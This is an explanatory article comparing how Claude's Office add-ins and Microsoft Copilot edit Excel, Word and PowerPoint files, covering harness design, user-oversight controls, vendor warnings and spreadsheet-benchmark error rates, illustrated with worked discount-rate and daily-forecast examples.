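# Claude and Microsoft Copilot in office software: reliability, human oversight and competition

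## How Claude and Copilot read and change office files

Claude is a family of large language models (programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to take in text and produce more of it) from the American company Anthropic. Microsoft Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft sells with Microsoft 365, its suite of office programs that includes Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Since the autumn of 2025, both have edited files as well as answered questions about them. They fill in cells, rewrite clauses and lay out slides. Companies rely on such files to price deals and sign contracts, so it matters how the edits are made, how often they are wrong and whether anyone notices.

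Anthropic and Microsoft compete in this market, but they are also partners, since Copilot can run on Claude. Most of what is publicly known about how Claude and Copilot work comes from the companies that sell them.

A language model needs a harness to open a workbook. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, runs the tools it calls and returns the results as text. A model that works through a task in several such rounds, with each result shaping the next step, is called an agent. Claude for Excel is an add-in, which is a program from another company that runs in a side panel of an office application and can read and change the open file. Copilot runs in a similar panel, but Microsoft builds it into Excel.

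The Excel agent became possible once models could work through repeated rounds of tool calls. In Microsoft's interview *How Excel got agentic*, Mukul Singh, a Microsoft director of science who worked on the agent, recalled that the best model available at the start failed after a couple of tool calls. Then OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model. Singh's team asked it for a pivot table (a summary table that Excel builds from raw data), and Excel returned an error because the target area already held data. Older models had repeated the same call or stopped, but o1 used the error message and tried something else. It still failed the team's harder scenarios, but the team continued the project because the model could recover from mistakes.

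### One request, step by step

Take the request "change the discount rate to 8%". Anthropic offers almost the same sentence as a sample prompt in its guide to Claude for Excel. A discount rate is the yearly percentage used to convert money due in the future into its value today. Suppose the workbook helps a firm decide whether to buy the right to a payment due in one year, and that it has five cells that matter:

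| Cell | Meaning | Content | Shows at 10% | Shows at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Discount rate | typed number | 10% | 8% |
| B2 | Payment due in one year | typed number | 118,800 | 118,800 |
| B3 | Value of that payment today | =B2/(1+B1) | 108,000 | 110,000 |
| B4 | Asking price | typed number | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| B5 | Gain or loss | =B3-B4 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

At 10% the firm should walk away, and at 8% it should buy.

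For *Inside Claude Office Add-ins*, the security company Pluto Security watched the traffic between the add-ins and Anthropic's servers. Each request contained standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new prompt, a list of available tools and a description of the open file. In Excel, that description included only the names of the sheets and how many rows and columns they had. When the testers opened a confidential workbook and asked "What's 47 times 23?", no cell contents left the machine.

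When the discount-rate request arrives, Claude has the workbook's outline but none of its figures. To read them, it has to call a tool, which Pluto Security identified as `get_range_as_csv`, and the harness returns a block of cells as comma-separated text. One call is enough for five cells, but in a workbook with forty sheets Claude has to judge where to look. If it never fetches a sheet that contains a second discount rate, that rate will stay at 10%.

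Copilot starts with more information about the workbook than Claude does. *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, a post on Microsoft's Excel blog by an employee with the user name tmobrien (2025), described the design when the feature was new. The harness sends a compact "blueprint" of the workbook along with the prompt. It covers the layout, values, objects such as charts, and the dependency graph, which shows which cells feed which others. The model can then request more detail. Sending the whole workbook, or all of the thousands of commands that Excel accepts, would have overwhelmed any model of the time. In the example, the blueprint could show at the start that B3 draws on B1 and B5 draws on B3, whereas Claude would have to work that out from the formulas it reads.

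To edit a sheet, Copilot's model writes a short piece of code rather than moving a mouse pointer. The harness runs the code through Excel's APIs, the programming interfaces that let other software control the application. Singh said a pivot table takes five to ten lines. Excel suits this approach because its engineers made every part of it programmable, which he said is true of very few Microsoft applications. But models are weak at Excel's commands because public examples are scarce, so Microsoft gives the model a condensed reference to the functions and objects. Anthropic has published less about this step, but *Enterprise readiness*, its guide for administrators, mentions scripts among the things Claude passes to its tools, which suggests a broadly similar arrangement.

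The right edit for this request is to put 8% in B1 and change nothing else. If whoever built the workbook typed the rate on three sheets or wrote it into formulas such as =B2/1.1, the agent has to find every copy.

Excel does the rest of the arithmetic without the language model. Because B1 has changed, Excel recalculates B3 and then B5, which depends on B3. Leaving this step to Excel is an advantage because it performs the same calculation the same way every time, and a language model may not.

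The last step is to check the result. The Excel team had noticed that many spreadsheet errors are silent: a formula returns a plausible value, and the mistake is noticed only after other analysis depends on it. According to tmobrien, the model therefore writes small tests of the expected outcome before each action and continues the loop if the result falls short. In this example, a test might be that B3 should read 110,000 and B5 should read 1,000. tmobrien credited this approach with "double-digit accuracy improvements" in Microsoft's own evaluations but gave no breakdown. Microsoft's current help page, *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, still describes Copilot as reviewing its results against the user's intent. Claude's visible aids are for the user, as Anthropic's add-in highlights each cell it updates and attaches an explanatory comment.

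A test that the model writes for itself may not catch the model's own misreading of the request. If the workbook also has a *customer* discount rate and the model picks that one by mistake, its test will probably check that the wrong cell changed, and pass.

### The right number in the wrong form

Suppose the agent changes B1 correctly but calculates the new value of the payment itself and types 110,000 over the formula in B3. A number typed where a formula should be is called a hardcoded value. Every figure on the sheet is right. B5 shows a gain of 1,000, the test from the previous paragraphs passes, and a user who checks the sum on a calculator will get the same result.

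A month later, interest rates have risen and a colleague sets B1 back to 10%. B3 should fall to 108,000 and B5 to a loss of 1,000, but neither changes, so the purchase still looks worthwhile when it no longer is. Excel shows no warning because a plain number in a cell is valid. The colleague made no mistake and has no particular reason to suspect an edit from last month.

The agent could also write =B2/1.08 in B3, which is harder to spot. The cell then contains a real formula that responds to changes in the payment but ignores B1. Comparing the current values with the expected ones won't reveal either fault, but changing B1 a second time, to 9% for example, and checking whether B5 changes will reveal both.

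Microsoft says it designed Copilot to address this by calculating in the sheet's own cells and keeping the chain of formulas intact. Singh also gave a commercial reason, saying that customers had proved willing to wait for a long task but wanted to see the working on the sheet. These statements describe what Microsoft set out to build, not how often Copilot works that way.

Searching for typed numbers is also not enough to find errors, because some cells, such as B1, B2 and B4, should contain them. *Using the Claude add-in for Excel*, from the accountants' body ICAEW, describes a test in which reviewers had Claude check a workbook for hard-coded figures. Claude found one, a conversion from an annual to a monthly interest rate inside an input cell, and the reviewers agreed that it was acceptable there. They concluded that the model applies its own assumptions if the user does not specify which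 exceptions are acceptable. One workbook is little evidence about reliability, but the example shows that what counts as "hardcoded" is partly a matter of convention.

Anthropic says Claude for Excel does not support data tables, a built-in Excel feature that recalculates a result for a range of inputs. Analysts often use data tables to show what a deal is worth at 6%, 7%, 8% and so on. If a user asks for such a grid, Claude will have to build it another way. It could use ordinary formulas, or it could try each rate in turn and paste in the answers. The pasted answers would be correct at first, but they would be hardcoded and would not update when other inputs changed.

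### Documents and slides

A Word memo about the same deal might give a discount rate of 10% on the first page, a present value of $108,000 on the third, and advice against buying in the last paragraph. If a user asks an assistant to change the rate to 8%, it edits the text on page one. The present value and the advice stay the same unless the model changes them too, so the memo would still advise against buying, which is wrong at the new rate.

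Nothing in Word links those three sentences. Word updates a few things, such as cross-references and tables of contents, but it can't detect that a paragraph is out of date. Excel, by contrast, flags some faults with codes such as #REF! for a broken reference or #DIV/0! for division by zero.

The add-in partly makes up for this by reading more. Pluto Security planted five marker strings across the eight sections of a Word document and asked the same irrelevant multiplication question. All five markers went to Anthropic, including a random string in the final paragraph, because Claude for Word sends the full text with every prompt. In Excel, formulas carry a change through even if the model has seen very little of the workbook, whereas in Word the model receives the stale figure but must detect it without help.

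What Claude changes also depends on how the user asks. Anthropic describes an editing mode for Word in which the user selects a passage and Claude changes only that passage, keeping the surrounding styles and numbering. This is a sensible protection against stray edits, but it also prevents Claude from correcting page three when the user has selected only the sentence on page one. Claude can make its edits as tracked changes, which the user can accept or reject in Word, but these don't show edits that Claude should have made and missed.

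With PowerPoint, the Claude add-in first sends slide identifiers and layout names, then fetches the text of particular slides when a prompt calls for it. Slides are also difficult because much of their quality is visual or a matter of house style. Singh said he thought the first PowerPoint agent his team released was the best they built, but it was "the one that everyone hated" because it designed slides from scratch and customers wanted their own templates and brand rules. In his view, an agent generally needs a set of actions and feedback from the thing it acts on. Excel provides both, but a slide provides no feedback when a number on it is out of date.

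Anthropic sells its add-ins partly on their ability to carry changes between programs. Its product page, *Claude for Microsoft 365*, says "Change one thing, and every open file catches up." Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* explains that the add-ins share a conversation, so Claude can read a value in the workbook and then edit the slide that quotes it. This is useful, but unlike a formula, it depends on Claude making a second edit. If someone later changes the value without asking Claude to update the slide, the slide will keep the old figure.

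### Three ways to use Claude on an office file

Anthropic's add-ins are the most direct way for Claude to work in office files. The four add-ins, for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, share one conversation and use Anthropic's own harness. They come with every paid Claude plan, and a company can also connect them to Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They offer only some of the Claude models, so the model menu in Excel may be shorter than the one on Claude's website. Claude for Excel does not run on iPads or Android devices, and it cannot handle macros, the small programs that many older workbooks contain.

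The second way is to pick Claude as the model inside Copilot. This option began in September 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* announced Claude for Researcher, Copilot's research tool, and for Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents. Excel followed. *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop* (tmobrien, 2026) explained that users could choose between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, or leave the choice to an "Auto" setting. Microsoft supplies the panel, the blueprint, the tools and the tests, and Claude is only the model. From the start, Microsoft kept the model separate from the part that handles the workbook so that its engineers could swap models quickly.

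Claude can also work with office files outside Microsoft's programs. Since September 2025, it has been able to create and edit Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in its own app (Anthropic, *Claude can now create and edit files*, 2025). Anthropic has since added its own editors. The newest is Claude Sheets, a spreadsheet inside Claude that teams can share and that has tabs, formulas and drop-down lists (Anthropic, *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data*, 2026). It is a beta with "simple spreadsheet functionality", and Anthropic points people who need more to an Excel export or the Excel add-in. Once an administrator allows it, a Microsoft 365 connector also lets Claude create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage.

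"Claude versus Copilot" is therefore an awkward comparison. Copilot is a product that runs models from several companies, while Claude is both a model family and a set of products. If a tester gave the five-cell workbook to Claude's add-in and to Copilot running a GPT model, and only one kept the formula in B3, the difference might come from the model or the harness. If both were running the same Claude model, the difference would come from the harness and its settings. To compare models, the tester would do better to switch between them within Copilot.

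The models available in Copilot can differ between Office programs on the same day. When Claude Opus 5 reached Copilot in the summer of 2026, Office Watch's *Claude's Opus 5 model in Microsoft 365 apps* found it in Excel's menu, while Word and PowerPoint offered only Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Office Watch, an independent news site about Microsoft's office software, advises against the Auto setting because users can't tell which model did the work. It also suspects Microsoft of steering them to the cheapest model, but offers no evidence. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026) reports that Microsoft added Grok models from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to all three programs in September, though only for customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, and only after an administrator switches them on.

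### What is current

Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025) introduced the Excel agent as "Agent Mode", but Microsoft now calls it "editing with Copilot". It is the default mode when the Copilot panel opens in Excel. The other modes are one that proposes a plan first and one that only chats. Microsoft says editing with Copilot became generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in April 2026.

The models change faster. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in late September 2026 and the small, cheap Haiku 5.5 in October, according to its *Release notes*. Microsoft added Opus 5.5 to Copilot the day it came out, and Claude Fable 5.2, from the tier above Opus, on 11 November. It also added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol in September. Users could select GPT-6.1 Sol by early October, according to Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026). A test result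 from early 2026 therefore describes models that both companies have since replaced several times, in harnesses that have probably changed too.

| Date | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | Claude creates and edits office files in its own app | Anthropic |
| 29 September 2025 | Agent Mode in Excel, early access | tmobrien |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude for Excel, beta for Max, Team and Enterprise plans | Anthropic |
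| 27 January 2026 | Agent Mode on Excel for Windows, after the web version in December | tmobrien |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude for PowerPoint | Anthropic |
| 11 March 2026 | Excel and PowerPoint add-ins share one conversation | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Copilot editing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, general release | Microsoft |
| 7 July 2026 | Claude can write files to OneDrive and SharePoint | Anthropic |
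| 16 September 2026 | Claude Docs and Claude Slides | Anthropic |
| 9 October 2026 | Office in Copilot announced | Microsoft |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Sheets, beta | Anthropic |

Many of the features Microsoft announces are not yet available to customers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 separate features in the news from Microsoft's November conference, of which 76 were generally available on 18 November. Most of those were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. For people who work in Word and Excel, Office Watch counted two new features that had actually arrived, Office in Copilot and a new home screen in the Copilot app. The features that had made the headlines required Frontier membership, an extra licence, or both.

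## What the vendors' documentation says about user control

Anthropic and Microsoft both tell users to check the assistant's work, and both build controls into the side panel to help them do it. Their help pages are the best public record of which controls exist, but they can't show whether people use the controls or whether the controls work, and they give no error rates. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says the company evaluated the product through "extensive manual and automatic testing" but gives no results. Help pages also go out of date, and some of these contradict each other. The contradiction about tracked changes in Word affects what a careful user should do.

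Here are the documented controls, sorted by when they come into play:

| | Copilot | Claude add-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Before an edit | Excel: plan mode and chat mode. Word: chat-only mode, and a preview to approve in shared documents | Excel: warning before overwriting data. Excel, Word and PowerPoint: confirmation of risky operations |
| During it | Excel: visible reasoning, live changes, Stop button. Word and PowerPoint: progress messages | None described in the current guides |
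| After it | Excel: questions about the change history. Word: tracked changes. All three: undo or version history | Excel: cell citations; highlighted changes (older guide only). Word: section citations, tracked changes. Excel and Word: undo |

### Editing is on by default

Copilot in Excel opens in edit mode, so the first request a user types can change the workbook. Suppose someone opens the five-cell workbook and types "What does this deal look like at 8%?", wanting only an answer. Copilot could reasonably answer by putting 8% in B1, which it can't do in chat mode. The workbook would then show a gain instead of a loss, and the user might not notice the change.

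This default leaves most of the checking until after the edit. Users who don't think about modes before typing have to find out what changed and reverse any mistakes. In a shared file, colleagues may see a mistake before the user corrects it. Microsoft warns that once the user saves the changes, everyone with access can see them, including people who have the file open. With autosave on, that happens almost at once, so Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning it off before experimenting. One argument for the default is that people open the panel to get work done, and if every edit needed approval, many would probably click through without reading.

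According to Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word*, Copilot opens in Word with edit mode on, and a user who wants only answers has to select "Chat only". Editing is also on by default in PowerPoint, according to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in PowerPoint*, updated in October 2026.

Word has a stricter rule for shared documents, where Copilot shows its proposed changes in the chat first and adds nothing until the user approves them. Microsoft says this is for confidentiality, because Copilot can draw on the user's own files and emails, and collaborators might see something they shouldn't. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* describes the preview as applying when Copilot is using Work IQ, the layer that brings in a company's data, so it isn't clear whether someone who only changes a figure in a shared memo would see one. Microsoft's Excel guides describe no preview for shared workbooks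 and only tell users to be careful.

Anthropic's guides to Claude in Excel, Word and PowerPoint don't mention edit, plan or chat modes. Users ask questions and give instructions in the same panel, and only the wording distinguishes them, so someone who wants advice without edits should say so.

Anthropic has one default that differs by plan, a setting called "Let Claude work across files" that allows a single conversation to change other open workbooks, documents and presentations. Anthropic turns it on for Pro and Max, its plans for individuals, and leaves it off for Team and Enterprise, where an administrator can also block it. The setting would help with stale memos, but a user looking at Excel then has edits to check in another window. Individual subscribers, who get it by default, are probably the least likely to have a colleague reviewing their files.

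### Before an edit

In plan mode, Copilot sets out its approach for the user to confirm before any work starts. For the discount-rate request, a plan might name the cell that Copilot intends to change, so the user could notice that it has picked the *customer* discount rate. A plan would help less if Copilot were about to replace the formula in B3 with a typed 110,000, because "update the present value" describes both that edit and the correct one.

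Edit mode may include a smaller preview. *Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates*, a May 2026 blog post from the software trainer Chris Menard Training, reports that Copilot highlights cells in purple before changing them. Microsoft's current Excel guides don't mention this. If the highlight still works that way, it would be useful here because only B1 should change, so purple over B3 would be a sign of a problem.

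Claude has no documented planning step, but Anthropic says the Excel add-in warns users before it overwrites existing data. Anthropic doesn't define "existing data". If the warning covers every filled cell, it would appear even for routine requests such as changing a discount rate, and users would soon learn to dismiss it. If it covers only bigger losses, such as one table overwriting another, Claude could replace a single formula without warning the user.

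All three add-ins also ask for confirmation before a "risky operation". Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, a support article from June 2026, listed the functions that trigger a pop-up in Excel, including WEBSERVICE, which fetches data from the internet, CALL, which runs outside code, and several functions that read or write files. The list is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an AI model mistakes text hidden in a file for instructions from its user. Some ordinary spreadsheet models also use functions on the list, such as INDIRECT, which turns text into a cell reference. But putting 8% in the wrong cell or typing 110,000 over a formula involves none of these functions, so the list doesn't cover such mistakes. Anthropic's current guides still describe the confirmation but don't specify which operations count as risky.

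Those guides also warn about what Claude might do "if allowed to act without verification", which suggests that users have some choice over how often it asks. A May 2026 blog post by MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, describes a toggle in the PowerPoint add-in between "Ask before edits" and "Accept all edits". "Ask before edits" would be the nearest thing Claude has to Copilot's plan mode. Anthropic's guides don't mention the toggle, so it is unclear which setting is the default or whether Excel has the toggle too.

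The firmest check Anthropic describes is for email. Claude for Outlook writes replies as drafts, and according to Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*, nothing goes out until the user clicks send. Email suits this arrangement because sending is a single act that the user controls. A workbook with autosave on has no comparable moment when an edit becomes final.

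### While the assistant works

Excel users can read Copilot's reasoning in the panel, watch the workbook change as Copilot edits it, and press Stop at any time. In March 2026 Microsoft warned that complex requests could take a few minutes, which is a long time for a user to keep watching. The Stop button is most useful when Copilot starts doing something obviously wrong, such as deleting a sheet. Microsoft doesn't say that stopping reverses the edits already made, so a user who stops Copilot partway will probably have a half-finished workbook and need to check which edits to undo.

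For PowerPoint, Topedia's *Copilot in PowerPoint has been enhanced with a new editing mode* (2026) describes messages that tell the user what Copilot is doing at each step. The technology news site The Decoder reported similar updates during longer edits in Word. These messages help a user follow the work, but if Copilot misreads the request, they will probably match the misreading, like the tests that the Excel agent writes for itself.

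Anthropic's current guides to the Excel, Word and PowerPoint add-ins don't describe a live view or a stop control. The add-in panel may well have both, but a company comparing the products from their documentation alone can't assume so.

### After an edit

Claude's citations in Excel link to cells. If a user asks how the gain of 1,000 in B5 was calculated, the answer should cite B3 and B4. Clicking the B3 citation takes the user to that cell, which will contain either the formula =B2/(1+B1) or a typed 110,000. The link makes checking quicker, but the user still has to know that B3 should contain a formula. Anthropic describes citations as part of Claude's answers, so a user may have to ask about an edit to get a citation for it.

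Claude's highlights and comments on updated cells would be a better clue, since B3 should not have changed at all. Anthropic described them in the June article, but the guide current in December 2026 mentions neither. On its Microsoft Marketplace page, Anthropic says less specifically that Claude "tracks every cell it changes".

That guide also omits the "Claude Log", an optional extra sheet on which Claude records its actions. In June, Anthropic had added that users could ask Claude to keep the log if it didn't do so automatically, which is a reason to doubt that the log is a complete record. Anthropic may have removed these features or may only have shortened the guide. A user can check whether the highlights still appear by making one trial edit.

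Copilot users can ask about a workbook's history. Microsoft suggests prompts such as "Tell me what Copilot has changed in this workbook" and "Who changed the formula in cell A3?" The colleague who set B1 back to 10% could ask the second question about B3 and might trace the fault to last month's edit, but only after noticing that something was wrong. Neither company's Excel guides describe a way to accept or reject an assistant's changes cell by cell.

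In Word, Claude can record its edits as tracked changes, but the user needs to make sure that tracking is on. Anthropic's Marketplace page says "edits land as a tracked change", which sounds automatic, but the company's guide to Claude for Word says this happens when the user enters tracked changes mode.

Microsoft's pages contradict each other more directly. The help page *Edit with Copilot in Word* says that Copilot can't turn Track Changes on or off, but that Word will track Copilot's edits if the user has already switched the feature on. In a mid-2026 notice to administrators, Microsoft said that Copilot "enables Track Changes with word-level precision" and that users can turn it on from Copilot. According to the help page, Copilot also can't add or modify comments, and may delete one by editing the paragraph it is attached to. According to the notice, Copilot can create, reply to and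 manage comments.

The notice is probably right for current desktop versions. It gave early July 2026 as the expected end of the general release, while the help page still describes editing in Word as "rolling out", long after Microsoft says it became generally available. But the notice covers only Windows and Mac. Turning on Track Changes before making a request works whichever document is correct.

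"Word-level precision" helps reviewers see what changed. If Word marks only the change from "10%" to "8%", the reviewer sees it immediately. If Copilot replaces the whole paragraph, Word may show the old paragraph struck out next to a nearly identical new one, and the reviewer has to compare the two to find the difference.

Both assistants can also summarise revisions. Microsoft suggested in April 2026 that users have Copilot put a "Review Summary" of unresolved changes and comments at the top of a document. Claude can summarise what the other side in a negotiation has changed and flag the revisions worth disputing. This could save a lot of time on a long contract, but a person who reads only the summary hasn't reviewed the edits themselves.

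Slides have the fewest controls. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft describes tracked changes or citations in its PowerPoint guide, and Topedia says users can undo a bad result through version history. One Copilot feature, "Review this presentation", offers suggestions without applying them automatically, according to the Microsoft notice in itelio's *PowerPoint for Windows desktop*. However, the feature is meant to improve a presentation's flow and clarity, so it does not replace checking the numbers.

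As a last resort, users can try to undo the changes. Anthropic said in June that users can always reverse Claude's changes with Excel's standard undo function, and Microsoft recommends using undo or returning to an earlier version of the file. However, *Recovering from Copilot Mistakes*, a lesson in a Codefinity online course, says Excel sometimes shows nothing to undo even after Copilot has changed the data. Although one lesson is weak evidence, keeping a copy of the file is an easy precaution. Anthropic advises starting from a trusted copy before asking Claude to make extensive edits, and Microsoft gave similar advice for critical workbooks when its Excel agent was in preview.

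### What the companies advise against

Anthropic does not recommend Claude for Excel for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification. For Word, it also does not recommend Claude for documents sent to the other party in a deal without human review, or for litigation filings without verification, and it says Claude should not replace legal or financial judgement. The PowerPoint add-in has the same limit on client deliverables, but the same guide includes sample prompts that "produce client-ready sections and summaries", which is consistent with the limit only if "client-ready" means ready for human review.

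Most of these limits allow Claude to do the work if a person checks it. Microsoft's advice on Copilot in Excel appears stricter. Microsoft tells users to avoid it for "decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, legal, or medical topics". But Microsoft's introduction to the product lists updating budgets and creating financial models among its uses. The five-cell workbook is meant to inform a financial decision, so a literal reader would not use Copilot on it. Microsoft may mean only that Copilot can build the model and a person should decide whether to buy. That offers limited protection, because the person will decide based on B5.

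On the same page as the warning, Microsoft tells users to review, edit and verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it, which is close to Anthropic's position. Its advice for PowerPoint is similar. Neither company explains what an adequate review of a workbook would involve. Recalculating today's figures by hand would count as a review but would miss the typed 110,000.

Users who run Claude inside Copilot get Copilot's modes and its Stop button, so Microsoft's documentation is the relevant guide for them. Anthropic documents its overwrite warning as a feature of its own add-in, and Microsoft's guides don't indicate that selecting Claude from the model menu adds the warning to Copilot.

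### The COPILOT function

Microsoft's bluntest accuracy warning was about =COPILOT(), a separate Excel function it released in preview in 2025. Users typed it into a cell as they would SUM. For example, =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) sent those cells to a language model and put the answers in the grid. ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* reported at the time that Microsoft told people not to use the function for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". The warning was still there in June 2026, when Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* directed users to ordinary formulas for such tasks and advised against using the function's output in financial reporting or legal documents.

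That warning no longer applies to anything on sale, because Microsoft has withdrawn the function. Microsoft announced the decision in August in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), and the function, which had never left preview, stopped being available on 14 September. Office Watch complained in *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) that Microsoft gave no technical reason, and guessed that the reasons were cost, legal risk and security. Microsoft says cells in old workbooks keep their existing answers until they recalculate, and then show a #NAME? error.

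The warning doesn't apply directly to Copilot's editing agent, because the function used the language model to calculate its results. Microsoft cautioned that those results might change over time even with the same inputs. When the agent works as intended, Excel does the arithmetic, though the agent can still write the wrong formula or put it in the wrong cell.

For work that no formula can do, the two are more alike. Microsoft suggests that former users of the function ask the Copilot panel to classify the entries in B2:B100 and add the results in a new column. The model still judges each entry. If it enters the labels as plain text, they won't change from one day to the next, but they also won't update when someone corrects an entry in column B. Office Watch objected to the replacement because a chat answer, unlike a formula, doesn't recalculate when its inputs change.

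## Benchmark tests of spreadsheet work

Benchmarks provide the error rates that the vendors' help pages omit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed grading rules, so researchers can compare models and products on the same work. On three demanding spreadsheet benchmarks from 2026, the best systems passed 16%, 35% and 38% of the tasks. None of the three included Copilot. How well these figures predict results on a real workbook depends on which tasks the researchers chose and how much of an attempt had to be right for it to pass.

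### Building a financial model from scratch

The 16% comes from MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents build 101 financial models, from rent-or-buy calculators to company valuations and debt schedules (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*). An agent starts with a workbook that contains instructions, assumptions and a list of questions with blank answer cells. The agent must then design the sheets, write the formulas and answer the questions from the finished model. Finance experts wrote every task, so the solutions are unlikely to have been in the AI models' training data. About half the tasks are "medium-hard" or "hard", and the longest would take someone with three years' modelling experience an estimated 33 hours.

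An attempt fails if any answer is wrong, missing or hardcoded, so an agent that typed 110,000 over the formula in the five-cell workbook would fail.

The workbook also has to meet most of 128 other criteria, which cover what a colleague would need to read, check and reuse it. For example, the assumptions should be in one place, a single labelled date should drive all the periods, and numbers should be right-aligned. Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of model, so each task uses between 105 and 126 of the full 129. The agents don't see the criteria, but they get a short file of "house standards" like the ones a firm gives its staff.

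The rule allows some failures because almost nobody would meet more than a hundred criteria without a mistake. The experts sorted the criteria into four levels of importance. A workbook can still pass if it fails up to one criterion at the top level (but never the one about correct answers), two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest. This also allows for errors by the grader, a language model that checks 109 of the criteria and wrongly fails a workbook on about 1.8% of those it meets. A flawless workbook would get about two false failures (109 × 0.018) and would still pass roughly 95% of the time.

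The top agent was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It passed 16% of the tasks, and many of the 20 or so agents passed none.

The agents did much better when judged only on their answers. The strongest ones got most of the easy tasks right. The best agent answered every question correctly on 59% of tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of hard tasks. So the most accurate agent must have produced many workbooks that had correct answers but failed for other reasons. Whether those reasons matter depends on how the workbook will be used. Someone who needs one number for a meeting can accept a cramped layout, but dates that only work for the current quarter are a problem for someone who has to rerun the model in the next one.

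Poeltl and colleagues also noticed that workbooks for harder tasks contained more wrong answers but looked no worse. The agents still delivered complete, tidy models with cover pages and working formulas, so a reviewer can't judge a workbook's accuracy by its appearance.

### A company's finances, day by day

One task, DayMonthYear, shows how ordinary the mistakes can be. The agent has to forecast a company's profit, cash, assets and liabilities for every day of ten years, then estimate the company's value and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues rate the task medium-hard and estimate that it would take a person about nine hours. No step is difficult, but the forecast covers 3,653 days, and most of them depend on the day before.

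Suppose the company has a cost of $100 a day, which it pays in cash. That comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. A tempting shortcut is to divide the year's $36,500 by twelve and charge $3,041.67 every month. Here is what the shortcut does to the cash balance:

| Month | Correct cost | A twelfth of the year's cost | Cash balance at month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $3,100 | $3,041.67 | $58.33 too high |
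| February | $2,800 | $3,041.67 | $183.33 too low |
| March | $3,100 | $3,041.67 | $125.00 too low |
| December | $3,100 | $3,041.67 | correct |

The error disappears by the end of December because both versions add up to $36,500, so someone who compares only the annual totals won't find it. For a company with costs in the millions, the same shortcut could make it look as if the company would run out of money in February when it wouldn't.

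Other errors don't cancel out. Some costs in this task average $100 a day over the whole week, but the company incurs them only from Monday to Friday, so the agent should record $140 per weekday, or $700 a week. An agent that records $100 per weekday reaches only $500 a week, and after 52 weeks its total for these costs is $10,400 too low.

An early omission affects the most figures because each day opens with the previous day's closing cash. If the agent forgets to deduct a $100 expense on the first day, cash is $100 too high that day and every day after. The monthly and yearly figures draw on the daily ones, so they are wrong too. An ordinary balance check will catch the error if the agent has recorded the expense in profit but not in cash, because the balance sheet will be out by $100. If the agent has left the expense out of both, the statements will still agree with each other and the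 check won't detect the error.

The valuation is also easy to get wrong. Excel's NPV function, which converts future cash into today's money, would give the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task is to value it on 20 July 2027. Without an adjustment for those 201 days, the result would look reasonable but be about 4% too low at a discount rate of 8%.

The discount rate in this task also depends on the value of the company's shares, which depends on the discount rate. The agent has to guess the share value, use it to calculate a new one, and repeat with the new value until the two match. If it guesses $60 million, gets $80 million and stops, it reports a value calculated with a discount rate that assumes the shares are worth $60 million.

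Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, running in the company's Claude Cowork app, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly, but it still failed the task. It had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its spreadsheet model broke when key inputs changed substantially. These were two faults at the highest level of importance, and the rule allows only one. Seven agents got the same question wrong, giving a balance of 933.6 million when the correct answer was that year's movement, 26.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Excel add-in built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, so its cash figure was wrong by about 47 million. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, skipped the daily calculation and modelled 120 months instead.

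### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues went through every attempt that contained a wrong answer and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a gross profit that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
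| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

The mix of errors changes with the strength of the model. For the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement account for 85% of the wrong attempts, and building or delivery errors for only 13%. For the eight agents based on other models, the split is 52% to 47%. The stronger agents have mostly stopped making mistakes that are obvious to anyone who opens the file, such as a blank cell or a #NAME? error. A salary paid twice comes from a working formula, so a reviewer will find it only by going back to the instructions. The agent's own tests are weak at catching such errors, since they tend to check the spreadsheet against the assumptions it was built on.

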